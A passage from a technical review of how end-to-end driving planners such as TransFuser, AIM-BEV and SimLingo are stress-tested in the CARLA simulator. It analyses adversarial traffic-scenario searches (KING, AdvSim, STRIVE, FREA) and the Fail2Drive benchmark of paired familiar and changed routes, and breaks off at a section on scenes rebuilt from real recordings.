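$$\frac{\mathrm{d}D_t}{\mathrm{d}\mathbf{a}_k^i} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial D_t}{\partial \mathbf{s}_t^i}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}\mathbf{s}_t^i}{\mathrm{d}\mathbf{a}_k^i}}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial D_t}{\partial \mathbf{s}_t^0}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}\mathbf{s}_t^0}{\mathrm{d}\mathbf{a}_k^i}}_{\text{indirect path}}$$

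The direct path describes how the agent's action changes its own position. In the intersection example, each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration brings the other car 2 metres closer to the crossing point by the time the ego vehicle arrives. The indirect path describes how the same action changes the ego vehicle's position by changing its planner's input and therefore how it drives. Calculating this effect requires differentiating through the planner and the renderer. This is possible for AIM-BEV, because a differentiable program draws its grid, but not for TransFuser, because CARLA's graphics engine provides no derivatives.

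KING omits the indirect path, so it treats the ego vehicle's trajectory as fixed when calculating each adjustment. This makes only the direction of the adjustment approximate. The ego vehicle still reacts in every simulated round, so the collisions KING finds involve a reacting planner.

### How often the search succeeded

Hanselmann and colleagues chose 80 routes, 20 from each of four CARLA maps, and ran the search on each route with one, two and four adversarial agents. Each search had 180 seconds on a single graphics processor. For comparison, they also attacked AIM-BEV with several black-box methods, which use only the final value of the search objective for each attempted drive and no derivatives of the motion. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each method found a collision.

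| Search method | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING (direct path only) | 86.25 | 82.50 | 78.75 | 82.50 |
| KING with both paths | 78.75 | 72.50 | 76.25 | 75.83 |
| CMA-ES (evolutionary search) | 67.50 | 75.00 | 62.50 | 68.33 |
| Random search | 62.50 | 68.75 | 68.75 | 66.67 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.75 | 68.75 | 63.75 | 65.00 |
| SimBA (greedy random search) | 60.00 | 71.25 | 61.25 | 64.17 |
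| Bandit-TD (estimated gradients) | 37.50 | 30.00 | 21.25 | 29.58 |

KING found a collision in 198 of the 240 scenes and CMA-ES, the best black-box method, in 164. The difference is 14 percentage points, which Hanselmann and colleagues report in relative terms as a "20% higher success rate". Including the indirect path made the search worse because each round took 3.27 seconds instead of 1.90, so fewer fit within the time limit. With the same number of rounds, the two versions did about equally well.

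The random search result is the most informative about AIM-BEV itself, because it shows that the planner's failures can be found without a sophisticated search method. Random changes to the other cars' actions produced a valid collision in 160 of 240 scenes. The time limit allowed roughly 130 attempts per scene, so two-thirds is the share of scenes where at least one attempt succeeded, not the share of random changes that cause a crash.

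An even simpler test in the supplementary material supports this. Hanselmann and colleagues took the car that came closest to hitting AIM-BEV, went back two seconds, and randomly shifted its position by up to a metre and its heading by up to 15°. They found collisions in 35 of 80 scenes, and their privileged expert could avoid 23 of the 35.

A scene without a collision is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one method found nothing in three minutes. A longer search might still find a case there where the planner fails.

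Hanselmann and colleagues report TransFuser results only for scenes with four adversarial agents. They write that TransFuser and AIM-BEV both collided in at least 80% of these scenes, although their table gives 78.75%, or 63 of 80, for AIM-BEV. They then had the expert drive the same scenes and found that about 20% had no solution for either planner. The supplement describes 76.25% of AIM-BEV's collisions as solvable, which would be about 48 of the 63. The search therefore found a crash that the expert could avoid in about 60% of AIM-BEV's starting scenes.

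### What the collisions look like

Hanselmann and colleagues sorted the solvable collisions into six clusters, according to how the two cars met. The examples in the table are AIM-BEV's.

| Cluster | Type of collision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Another car cuts in, or the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead | Hits a slow car while turning |
| b | Head-on | Takes a turn too wide and hits a car slightly off the centre of its lane |
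| c | Merging | Changes lanes unsafely in a roundabout |
| d | Side collision with oncoming traffic | Fails to yield to a car that turns aggressively |
| e | The ego vehicle drives into the side of a crossing car | Doesn't brake when traffic in the intersection fails to yield |
| f | A crossing car drives into the side of the ego vehicle | Enters an intersection when it isn't safe to continue |

Clusters a and b were the most common for both planners, but the failures were spread fairly evenly over all six clusters. KING had therefore found more than one reliable way to cause a collision.

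In the TransFuser case that Hanselmann and colleagues describe in most detail, the adversarial agent drives into an intersection and stops there, and TransFuser does not slow down enough to avoid hitting it. The agent does this without extreme acceleration or swerving, and a careful driver could be expected to handle a stationary car ahead. In other examples, TransFuser has trouble with merging traffic, or relies on other cars keeping to the centre of their lanes and stopping at the usual points at intersections.

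AIM-BEV shares many of TransFuser's problems even though its input contains no detection errors, so better detection alone would probably not have solved them. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute the shared failures to gaps in the training data, but the attacks don't test that explanation.

### Other ways to search

KING took its idea of adjusting a car's actions step by step from *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), which also edited the sensor data to match. *AdvSim* started from recorded drives in North American cities and varied another car's acceleration, path curvature, and starting position, heading and speed. For each variation, it edited the recorded LiDAR scan by removing the car from its old place, filling in the background behind it, and adding it at its new place with the shadow it would cast. It could then attack complete driving systems without access to their internal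 calculations.

The four planners tested were LiDAR-based, and none came from the TransFuser family. The table shows how many of the planned paths led to a collision within five seconds.

| Planner | Original scenes | Optimised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| IL, a plain imitation planner | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP, which learns a cost map | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT, which combines learned and hand-written costs | 12.1% | 31.6% |
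| P3, which predicts which areas will be occupied | 8.5% | 32.0% |

IL, the planner most closely related to AIM and TransFuser, had the smallest rise in collision rate, but it started with by far the highest rate, so the small rise is little evidence of robustness. More importantly, the test is open-loop. Each planner receives one second of LiDAR data and commits to a five-second plan, so it can't brake if the other car does something unexpected in the third second. These rates therefore can't be compared with KING's.

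*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) puts more weight on realistic motion. Its method, STRIVE, first trains a neural network on recorded traffic to turn a short list of numbers for each car, its latent code, into a plausible path. The search then adjusts these codes instead of the steering and acceleration. Like KING, it follows gradients, but it accounts for the planner's reactions by running the gradients through an imitation of the planner, which the traffic network learns during the search. For a rule-based planner, the imitation ended up 1.23 metres off on average, which is acceptable for a car about 4 metres long.

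STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4% of scenes with the rule-based planner, up from 1.2% before the search, and in 43.7% of scenes with a planner that replayed the recorded human path and could not react. Both planners received the exact positions of all vehicles, so the results are weak evidence about camera-based imitation planners. The rule-based planner was also handicapped because it could not change lanes.

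The results leave open whether gradients are generally better than black-box search. Wang and colleagues found Bayesian optimisation the most effective of their methods, ahead of two that estimated gradients from repeated trials. Rempe and colleagues found that estimating gradients through a reacting planner was about 40 times slower than using their learned imitation of the planner. KING's advantage seems to come from having exact derivatives of the cars' motion that are quick to compute, rather than from using gradients alone.

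*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) combines several attacks in one CARLA test. It applies four generation methods to eight types of pre-crash situation, with ten routes for each. One method varies the starting positions of other road users, another uses AdvSim's search over paths, a third tries out parameters of hand-written scripts, and the last optimises paths under added constraints. Xu and colleagues generated 3,140 scenes and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of four test agents crashed. All four agents were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), not imitation.

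The reported results are for the same four types of agent that were used to select the scenes. Each scene was kept because at least two of the four crashed in it, so their average collision rate can't be much below 50%, however well they drive elsewhere. The reported rates, such as 82.9% for one agent and 60.3% for another, are useful for ranking the agents but exaggerate how often they fail. The selection also favours unavoidable crashes, because all four agents will crash in a scene where no driver could prevent a collision.

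| Study | What the search changes | Planners it attacked | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanselmann and colleagues | Steering and acceleration at each step | AIM-BEV, TransFuser (version 1) | closed-loop |
| Wang and colleagues | Acceleration, path curvature, starting state | Four LiDAR-based planners | open-loop |
| Rempe and colleagues | Latent codes of a learned traffic model | Replayed human path; rule-based planner | open-loop for the replay, closed-loop for the rules |
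| Xu and colleagues | Starting positions, paths or script parameters | Four reinforcement-learning agents | closed-loop |

### Who is at fault

KING counts any contact between the ego vehicle and an adversarial agent as a success. The cost function contains no traffic rules, so an adversarial agent may cross into the opposing lane or take another car's right of way without penalty. The simulation also has no traffic lights, so when two cars meet in an intersection, it may be impossible to decide which should have waited.

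Collisions from behind are the clearest example of crashes that are of little use for judging a planner. In STRIVE's results, they had the highest share of unsolvable scenes, which Rempe and colleagues attributed to the following car's negligence. In *ReGentS*, Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of KING. They ran it on 200 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with up to 32 vehicles in each, and found that in many of its collisions another car drove into the back of the ego vehicle.

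The remedy was to exclude cars that were standing still or that spent most of the original scene in a 45° sector behind the ego vehicle. With these exclusions and a restriction on steering, the search caused collisions in 60% of the previously collision-free scenes, compared with 49% for the original KING, so a high success rate didn't depend on rear-end hits. However, the planner, a version of AIM-BEV adapted to the Waymo data, already collided in 25.5% of the unmodified scenes. It's hard to know how far results from attacking such a weak planner generalise.

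Whether a driver is at fault is also a separate question from whether the driver could have avoided the crash. A driver who hits a car stopped in an intersection may share the blame with the person who stopped there, but should still have braked. Crashes in clusters a and e, where the ego vehicle drives into something in front of it, are the most useful for judging a planner. The least useful are in cluster f, where the other car drives into the ego vehicle's side and may have had plenty of time to stop.

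### How plausible the motion is

The bicycle model ensures that a car could physically make the movement, but not that a driver would. The supplement to *KING* shows adversarial agents drifting into opposing lanes and changing lanes for no apparent reason. Some of these agents never come near the ego vehicle. Hanselmann and colleagues mention penalising agents for leaving the lane centre as a possible fix, but warn that this might also exclude the unusual situations they want to find.

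Yin and colleagues found that the gradient can make an adversarial car swing from side to side. Suppose the car is ahead of the ego vehicle and 5° to its left, and is heading 10° to the left. The gap between them grows with the part of the car's speed directed away from the ego vehicle, which is proportional to the cosine of 10° − 5°. Turning further left, to 20°, reduces the cosine from 0.996 to 0.966, so the gradient turns the car away, although braking would close the gap much more effectively. Each adjustment makes the next one larger, which causes the swinging. *ReGentS* cancels the steering adjustment for cars in this position, so they brake instead.

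KING's use of an average distance has a similar side effect. In one scene, a car that was about to turn right and leave an intersection veered back towards the ego vehicle, because staying close for the rest of the scene reduced the average. In another, the search targeted the nearest car, which was parked, instead of a turning car that could have caused a more instructive crash.

To measure how much a learned traffic model helps, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a bicycle-model search in the style of AdvSim, on scenes where both had caused a collision with the replayed human path. STRIVE's adversarial agents accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s² on average) and left the road in fewer scenes (10.8% against 16.5%). A larger share of its scenes was solvable (83.5% against 73.4%). Another measure, how likely the motion is under STRIVE's own traffic model, favours STRIVE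 almost by definition.

Some of KING's collisions involve behaviour well within what real drivers do, such as stopping in an intersection, moving slowly through a turn or sitting slightly off the lane centre. The headline rate of 80% combines these collisions with ones that required stranger behaviour, without a separate count of each.

### Whether anyone could have avoided the crash

The studies use different tests of whether a collision was avoidable. Hanselmann and colleagues let their privileged expert drive the finished scene. Rempe and colleagues search for a path that avoids the collision while the other cars keep to their own paths. Wang and colleagues require that the original human driver's path remain free of collisions.

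The check in *AdvSim* guarantees that a safe path exists, but not that the planner could still reach it. A planner that has already moved half a lane away from the human's path may be unable to return to it. STRIVE's search has an advantage over any real driver because it uses every car's future path.

KING's expert has much more information about the present than TransFuser does, though none about the future. It receives the exact position, speed, steering and throttle of every vehicle within 30 metres in all directions, while version 1 of TransFuser receives only a single moment's view of the area ahead. When a car accelerates towards an intersection from the side, the expert can start braking before TransFuser's input contains any evidence of the danger.

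AIM-BEV has a milder form of the same problem because its grid covers only the area ahead and to the sides. According to the supplement, this makes merging especially difficult, since a car approaching from behind is not in the grid. Some of AIM-BEV's solvable collisions therefore result from its limited field of view rather than its planning.

The expert may also avoid a collision without reacting to anything. The adversarial agents follow fixed paths once the search has finished, so a car that drives slightly faster or slower may not be at the collision point when they reach it. This seems to happen often. When Hanselmann and colleagues trained AIM-BEV further on ordinary traffic alone, it avoided a collision in about 43% of a held-out set of KING scenarios, all of which had made the original model crash.

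On the other hand, the expert reacts to a predicted collision only by braking, so KING's check classes a scene as unsolvable if swerving would have avoided the collision but braking would not. The true share of avoidable collisions could therefore be higher or lower than the figures suggest. A more relevant check would use a driver with the same sensors as the planner under test, but none of these studies includes such a check.

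Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, deal with avoidability during the attack instead of afterwards. They define a function $h$ that is negative while the ego vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every other car and positive when it doesn't. The best that any driver can achieve from state $s$ is then

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of driving. If $V_h^*(s)$ is positive, no way of driving can keep the minimum distance from then on. Chen and colleagues train a network to estimate this value from recorded simulator drives. They then use reinforcement learning to train the adversarial agents, which earn their reward for aggressive driving only while the estimate says that the ego vehicle can still escape. Otherwise the training pushes them to back off.

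This restriction greatly reduces collisions. Chen and colleagues tested the imitation planner PlanT on intersections in CARLA's Town05. It collided in 61% of runs against unrestricted adversarial agents, 10% against restricted ones and 1% in normal traffic. The privileged expert collided in 36%, 4% and 0% of runs respectively. PlanT therefore still did worse than the expert when collisions were supposedly avoidable, but the gap was 6 percentage points, compared with 25 under the unrestricted attack. Chen and colleagues caution that their estimate changes with the training settings because they had limited data, so the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions is uncertain.

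Chen and colleagues also ran their own version of KING against the expert, which collided in 76.67% of runs. Hanselmann and colleagues had found that the expert could solve most KING scenes, but those scenes were optimised against AIM-BEV or TransFuser. Avoiding a collision designed for another driver is much easier than avoiding one produced by a search that adapts to your own reactions. A high collision rate under KING therefore doesn't by itself show that a planner is unusually bad, since even the expert, which has perfect information about the present, can have one.

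### How far the results apply to other planners

Wang and colleagues tested whether scenes optimised to make one planner collide also cause collisions in another. Scenes optimised against NMP made it collide 42.2% of the time, but P3 collided in only 14.0% of them, not far above its 8.5% on the original recordings. Scenes optimised against P3, which had the lowest original collision rate, transferred better, and the other three planners collided in 22% to 26% of them. Testing a new planner on a fixed collection of old attacks may therefore make it look safer than a fresh search would.

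Hanselmann and colleagues attacked the first version of TransFuser, from 2021, and none of the other studies compared here attacked any TransFuser model. The 80% figure can't be carried over to TransFuser++ or TFv6, because they have different outputs, better experts and training data with many more dangerous events.

KING may also need changes before it can test these newer models properly. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect path becomes more important as planners become harder to attack. If a planner reacts strongly to other cars, a search that ignores this reaction will more often adjust the traffic in the wrong direction. A low collision rate for TFv6 under the original KING could then mean either that the planner is safer or that the search no longer works well, and telling which would require a second attack method.

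## Results when one feature of a familiar scene is changed

A search like KING adjusts the paths of several cars over 20 seconds, so when the planner crashes, it is rarely clear which feature of the scene was responsible. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses a more controlled method. It takes types of scene that appear in the planners' training data, changes one thing in each, and tests every planner on both versions. The difficulty comes from things that CARLA's standard traffic lacks, such as a pig crossing the road or hay bales across both lanes, and not from anyone trying to hit the ego vehicle.

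### How the route pairs work

Fail2Drive consists of 100 pairs of routes in Town13, a CARLA map of about 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural areas. The routes average 219 metres, short enough for a failure to have one likely cause. Both routes in a pair have the same roads and the same starting points and destinations for traffic. The familiar route uses an unmodified CARLA scene, and the changed route adds, removes or replaces the feature under test. Training planners on the benchmark's routes, scenario definitions or new objects is not allowed.

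TransFuser++ failed on 38.9% of the changed routes and 21.5% of the familiar ones, which had the same locations and traffic set-up. It gets into trouble even in ordinary merges and left turns, so the changes can account for only the difference of 17.4 percentage points, less than half of the failures on the changed routes. A planner that has never driven in Town13 is at a disadvantage on both routes of a pair, so this effect largely cancels out in the comparison.

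*Safe2Drive* (2026) adds 100 scenes with work zones, jaywalkers and hidden road users to Bench2Drive but doesn't pair them with familiar versions, which makes the results much harder to interpret. LEAD, the work behind TFv6, had a driving score of 94.70 on the original Bench2Drive routes and 39.95 on the new ones. That fall is far steeper than any planner's overall fall in Fail2Drive, but the comparison can't show how much of it is due to unfamiliarity, because the new scenes may also be harder.

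Gerstenecker and colleagues built 17 classes of changed scene and grouped them by the response they require.

| Required response | Class | Changed route | Familiar route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | Animals | An animal crosses the road | A pedestrian crosses |
| | RightOfWay | An ordinary vehicle takes the ego vehicle's priority at a junction | An emergency vehicle does so |
| | HardBrakeNoLights | The car ahead brakes hard without brake lights | It brakes with working lights |
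| | PedestrianOtherBlocker | A pedestrian emerges from behind an unfamiliar object | The object is a standard CARLA one |
| | ObscuredStop | Snow, stickers or other textures partly cover a stop sign | The sign is clear |
| Steer around something | BadParking | A parked vehicle juts into the lane at an unusual angle or place | It stands in CARLA's usual position |
| | CustomObstacle | Unfamiliar objects block the lane | A parked vehicle or roadworks block it |
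| | ConstructionPermutations | Roadworks have missing or different signs and cones | The roadworks are standard |
| Do something rarely shown in training | PedestriansOnRoad | Pedestrians walk along the lane | No event |
| | ConstructionPedestrian | A pedestrian crosses while the car passes roadworks | Roadworks only |
| | FullyBlocked | Objects block the whole road for 60 seconds | No event |
| | Wall | A wall blocks the road for 60 seconds, usually with a road printed on it | No event |
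| Ignore something harmless | RightConstruction | Roadworks stand to the right of the road | No event |
| | OppositeConstruction | Roadworks stand in the opposite lane | No event |
| | PassableObstacles | Objects on or near the road leave room to pass | No obstacles |
| | ImageOnObject | An advertisement or bus stop shows a printed child or red light | No printed image |
| | PedestrianCrowd | A crowd stands on the pavement | No crowd |

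Some pairs isolate unfamiliarity better than others. In the first eight classes, the two routes contain comparable events, such as a pedestrian in the familiar route and a deer in the changed one. In the four classes that require new behaviour, the changed route adds an event, so a planner may do worse there because the situation is unfamiliar, because the task is harder, or both.

The expert, PDMLite-F2D, is a version of PDM-Lite that Gerstenecker and colleagues extended to cover the new scenes. It succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so the scenes are solvable, at least for a driver with perfect information and rules written for them.

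### Measuring the drop

Fail2Drive uses Bench2Drive's driving score and success rate. For either measure, if $m_{fam}$ is the result on the familiar routes and $m_{ch}$ the result on the changed ones, the relative change is

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{m_{ch} - m_{fam}}{m_{fam}}$$

TransFuser++'s success rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, so

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{61.1 - 78.5}{78.5} = -22.2\%$$

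Its driving score fell by only 9.5%, from 83.3 to 75.4, because failed routes still earn partial credit. To combine the two measures, Gerstenecker and colleagues use their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower value:

$$HM = \frac{2 \times DS \times SR}{DS + SR}$$

The harmonic mean for TransFuser++ is 2 × 83.3 × 78.5 / 161.8 = 80.8 on the familiar routes and 2 × 75.4 × 61.1 / 136.5 = 67.5 on the changed routes, a relative drop of 16.5%. If no run in a class succeeds, the harmonic mean is zero however high the driving score is. A zero in the results below therefore means that every run had at least one infraction, not that the car never moved.

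Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned planners with three random seeds each. On the changed routes, success rates fell by an average of 22.8% and harmonic means by 16.3%. Relative drops can mislead when a planner starts from a low score. TCP, an older camera-based planner, lost only 0.8% of its driving score, but that score was 24.7 on the familiar routes.

For this reason they concentrated on four planners with harmonic means above 70 on the familiar routes. TransFuser++ uses a camera and LiDAR, and HiP-AD uses six cameras. SimLingo, a vision-language model, uses one front camera and can describe its driving in words. PlanT 2.0 has no sensors and receives the true positions of surrounding objects from the simulator. The paper cites the 2023 publication for TransFuser++, but the Bench2Drive score it lists, 84.2, belongs to the 2024 model. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026)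 also dates these results to the 2024 version, so the checkpoint is almost certainly TFv5.

The table gives each planner's harmonic mean on the changed routes, with the relative change from the familiar ones in brackets.

| Required response | TransFuser++ | HiP-AD | SimLingo | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
| Steer around something | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
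| New behaviour | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |
| Ignore something harmless | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |

PlanT 2.0 had the highest overall score of the four on the familiar routes, 86.4, but fell to 64.8 on the changed ones, below TransFuser++. This drop occurred even though PlanT 2.0 is given the exact position of every object. AIM-BEV was similarly vulnerable to KING despite having an error-free grid as input.

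### Pedestrians, animals and ordinary cars

The steepest reported fall in score involving a road user came when a small group of pedestrians walked ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. The planner should follow them at a safe distance or overtake safely. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.50 on the empty road to 19.68, with collisions in 87% of runs. It slowed down, but its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it eventually drove into the pedestrians. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake them, with mixed success.

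A common error was to drive too close to the group of pedestrians and then hit it when it paused. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe the failure as consistent across models and conclude that skill at following vehicles doesn't carry over to pedestrians. But they give separate figures only for SimLingo, so it isn't clear how often TransFuser++ hit anyone in this class.

Fail2Drive adds 17 animal models to CARLA, including deer, zebras, pigs and crocodiles. It reports that TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, upright legs, such as deer and zebras, and often misclassified or ignored low, compact ones. In one example, HiP-AD detected an animal as a pedestrian and drew the box around its legs. Both planners seem to react to an animal when part of it looks enough like a person. A car has as much reason to brake for a pig as for a deer, but the pig's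 shape has less in common with the pedestrians in the training data.

The right-of-way scenes most resemble the red-light runner in the intersection example. In CARLA's standard version, an emergency vehicle crosses the junction when the ego vehicle has priority. Fail2Drive replaces it with an ordinary vehicle. Collisions increased noticeably for SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, and Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that both planners have learned that only emergency vehicles break the priority rule. Fail2Drive doesn't report this failure for TransFuser++ or HiP-AD.

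A planner could pass every scripted test with an ambulance by learning how to respond to ambulances, without learning that any vehicle on a collision course is dangerous. Failure to recognise the car in camera images can't explain PlanT 2.0's result, because the simulator supplies the car's position directly.

### Blocked roads and unfamiliar obstacles

When trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, the planner only has to stop and wait. The obstacle disappears after 60 seconds, well before CARLA's 180-second limit for an inactive car. Of the four planners, TransFuser++ had the smallest drop (26.7%) and PlanT 2.0 the largest (69.5%), but even TransFuser++ did not stop reliably. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) independently reports that SimLingo often kept its speed in these scenes and hit the blocking vehicle.

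In one crash, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still selected full speed, so better detection would not have prevented the crash.

TransFuser++ made a different error with unfamiliar objects blocking a single lane. In one example from Gerstenecker and colleagues, it drew no box around a large obstacle that was clearly visible in both the camera image and the LiDAR data, and failed to avoid it. All four planners did badly in this class, with a harmonic mean of 22.78 for TransFuser++ and between 11.44 and 11.90 for the other three. Many of the objects come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so unusual graphics are unlikely to be the main reason for the failures.

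In the LiDAR example, the obstacle was not hidden or out of range, because the laser had measured it, but TransFuser++ did not change its path in response. The network has no built-in rule against driving into a cluster of laser points in its lane. It has to learn from examples which patterns of points call for braking or steering, and it had evidently learned this for some familiar objects but not for solid objects in general.

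The missing box is weaker evidence about the planned path, because TransFuser++ predicts boxes as an additional task alongside its driving plan. The accuracy of its boxes does not reliably predict whether it will avoid a crash. When a parked car stood at an unusual angle, TransFuser++ often predicted a box at the angle CARLA normally uses, yet sometimes still got past the car. On the blocked road, it predicted a correct box but crashed.

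Roadworks gave the clearest evidence that some planners respond to particular cues instead of the blocked lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed either the main warning sign or the cones, but left the obstruction in place. Without the sign, TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33.15 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.74 to 56.12. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's fell from 100 to zero.

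The paper interprets the contrast with SimLingo as TransFuser++ overfitting to the pattern that standard roadworks produce in the LiDAR data. This is plausible, but the two planners also differ in their networks and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the LiDAR. Removing the sign from only the camera image or only the LiDAR data would be a more direct test. TransFuser++'s starting score of 33.15 shows that it already failed at most standard roadworks, which fits the earlier finding that TFv5 tends to stay in the oncoming lane once the cones leave its view.

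The most extreme test puts a wall across the road. In four out of five cases, the wall shows a full-size photograph of a road. All four planners' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. In another case, it recognised that a wall was blocking the road, but changed lanes to avoid it and crashed. TransFuser++ did not detect or react to the wall, although a printed picture has no effect on its LiDAR.

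The optical illusion created by the photograph can't explain every failure. PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images, and its score also fell to zero. Every planner's score also fell to zero for the class as a whole, which includes plain brick. More generally, as in the other blocked-road scenes, the planners don't reliably stop when there is no way through. The photograph probably makes this problem worse for planners with cameras.

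### Reactions that carried over

The planners were much better at slowing down or stopping for unfamiliar things than at steering around them. Their harmonic means fell by an average of 7.2% in the classes that require braking, compared with 33.6% in those that require steering. TransFuser++ still scored 77.0 in the braking classes, so what it had learned about danger ahead applies beyond CARLA's standard pedestrians and vehicles, although it missed some of the smaller animals.

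Obscured stop signs had no effect on three of the four planners, including TransFuser++. SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises as a failure to stop. This is much less dangerous than driving through the junction, but both count equally against the success rate.

Irrelevant features such as roadworks off its path, crowds on the pavement and pictures of children on bus stops also barely affected TransFuser++, which kept a harmonic mean of 93.7. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower on average in such scenes. PlanT 2.0 swerved around roadworks that weren't in its way and around a mailbox on the centre line, which it seemed to treat like a traffic cone. Its developers had already found this sensitivity in open-loop tests.

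A planner that ignored every unfamiliar object would score very well in these classes but crash into the objects that blocked its lane, so a high score here doesn't necessarily mean that a planner can identify harmless objects. TransFuser++ partly fits this pattern, scoring 93.7 when the correct response was to do nothing and 22.78 when unfamiliar objects required it to steer. The two scores are best interpreted together, since a planner has to distinguish between the two situations to do well in both.

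### TFv6 and other planners of 2026

Gerstenecker and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for Fail2Drive, and several later papers report results on it. The table combines the original figures with those Ling and colleagues list for newer planners. BridgeDrive builds on TFv6's image and LiDAR network. BevAD, AlignDrive and BLUE use only cameras. BLUE is a version of SimLingo that generates text only when this is likely to improve its driving.

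| Planner | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Loss in points | Harmonic mean, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ (TFv5) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 67.5 |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 | 74.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 | 78.3 |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 14.6 | 74.9 |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 13.0 | 65.5 |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 25.0 | 65.6 |
| PDMLite-F2D (privileged expert) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 94.6 |

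TFv6 beats TFv5 by 14.8 points on the familiar routes but by only 9.6 on the changed ones. It is within 4 points of the expert on the familiar routes but almost 25 points behind on the changed ones, and its failure rate rises from 6.7% to 29.3%. Much of the improvement from TFv5 to TFv6 therefore seems to be specific to CARLA's standard events.

TFv6 loses more points than TFv5 because it started with a higher score. It still completes more of the changed routes, so the larger drop doesn't make it less safe than TFv5 in unfamiliar scenes. The totals don't show which of TFv5's failures remain in TFv6, so they aren't evidence that it also ignores obstacles in its LiDAR data or crashes at every printed wall.

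BevAD's result also suggests that LiDAR is not a complete solution. BevAD uses six cameras and no LiDAR, yet it has practically the same harmonic mean as TFv6 on the changed routes and a slightly higher driving score, 82.3 against 79.5.

Some later scores are much higher but not directly comparable with earlier ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, combined existing planners with separate driving skills, such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane. With these skills added, BridgeDrive's success rate on the changed routes rose from 75.0% to 94.0%. However, they had used 68 of Fail2Drive's 200 routes to revise and check their system, improving the code around the planner's network but leaving the network itself unchanged.

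On the other 132 routes, familiar and changed together, the system improved a different planner, AutoMoT, from 68.9% to 94.7%, so it had not simply been tuned to individual routes. But these routes come from the same 17 classes, and the developers may already have dealt with a similar blockage or animal elsewhere. A version they froze before making any revisions on Fail2Drive raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64% to 82%. This result better estimates how well the system copes with situations its developers had not prepared for.

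### Sample sizes and the choice of changes

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs across 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, and repeating each route with three seeds adds no new scenes. SimLingo's 87% collision rate with pedestrians in the lane would be 13 of 15 runs if that class has five routes. For a class of six routes, the standard error of a success rate can reach 20 percentage points. Class results are therefore reliable for showing that a planner went from nearly always succeeding to never succeeding, but not for ranking planners with similar scores.

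The overall drop is more certain. TransFuser++ lost 17.4 points, with a standard error of about 6.4 points if the pairing of routes is ignored. Accounting for the pairing should reduce that error, because the comparison uses the same places. TFv6's 9.6-point advantage over TFv5 on the changed routes is less certain, with a standard error of up to 6.7 points by the same calculation.

The size of the overall drop also depends on the choice of changes, which Gerstenecker and colleagues selected by hand to test whether planners rely on superficial cues, not to match how often the changes occur on real roads. If the wall class has five pairs, as their description suggests, it accounts for about 5 of the 17.4 points that TransFuser++ lost. Replacing those walls with more obscured stop signs would make the same planner look considerably more robust. Other researchers can add classes with Fail2Drive's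 scene-building tools, which would help, but no finite list can cover every unusual event.

All these scenes use CARLA's graphics, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. A planner trained on real traffic might have seen animals and irregular roadworks, or might rely on different, untested cues. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a few hundred real camera frames in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They remove a pedestrian from each frame or make the frame look like night, check the edit with an independent detector, and measure how much the planned path changes. This can distinguish a planner that reacts to the pedestrian from one that seems safe only because it always plans a short path. Most of their measures stabilized within a few dozen frames, but testing whether the reaction grows with the danger took hundreds. The test is open-loop, so it can't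 show whether a planner that reacts would stop in time.

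## Results in scenes rebuilt from real recordings

The CARLA results don't show whether planners trained on real camera images have similar weaknesses. Staging head-on near-misses on public roads would be dangerous, so several groups use a computer to alter recordings of ordinary drives. Most of their results are for UniAD and VAD, two camera-based planners from 2023 that learned from recorded human driving. These results are only indirect evidence about TransFuser, but they help to show whether the failures in CARLA are specific to simulated images.

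### How a recorded drive becomes a test

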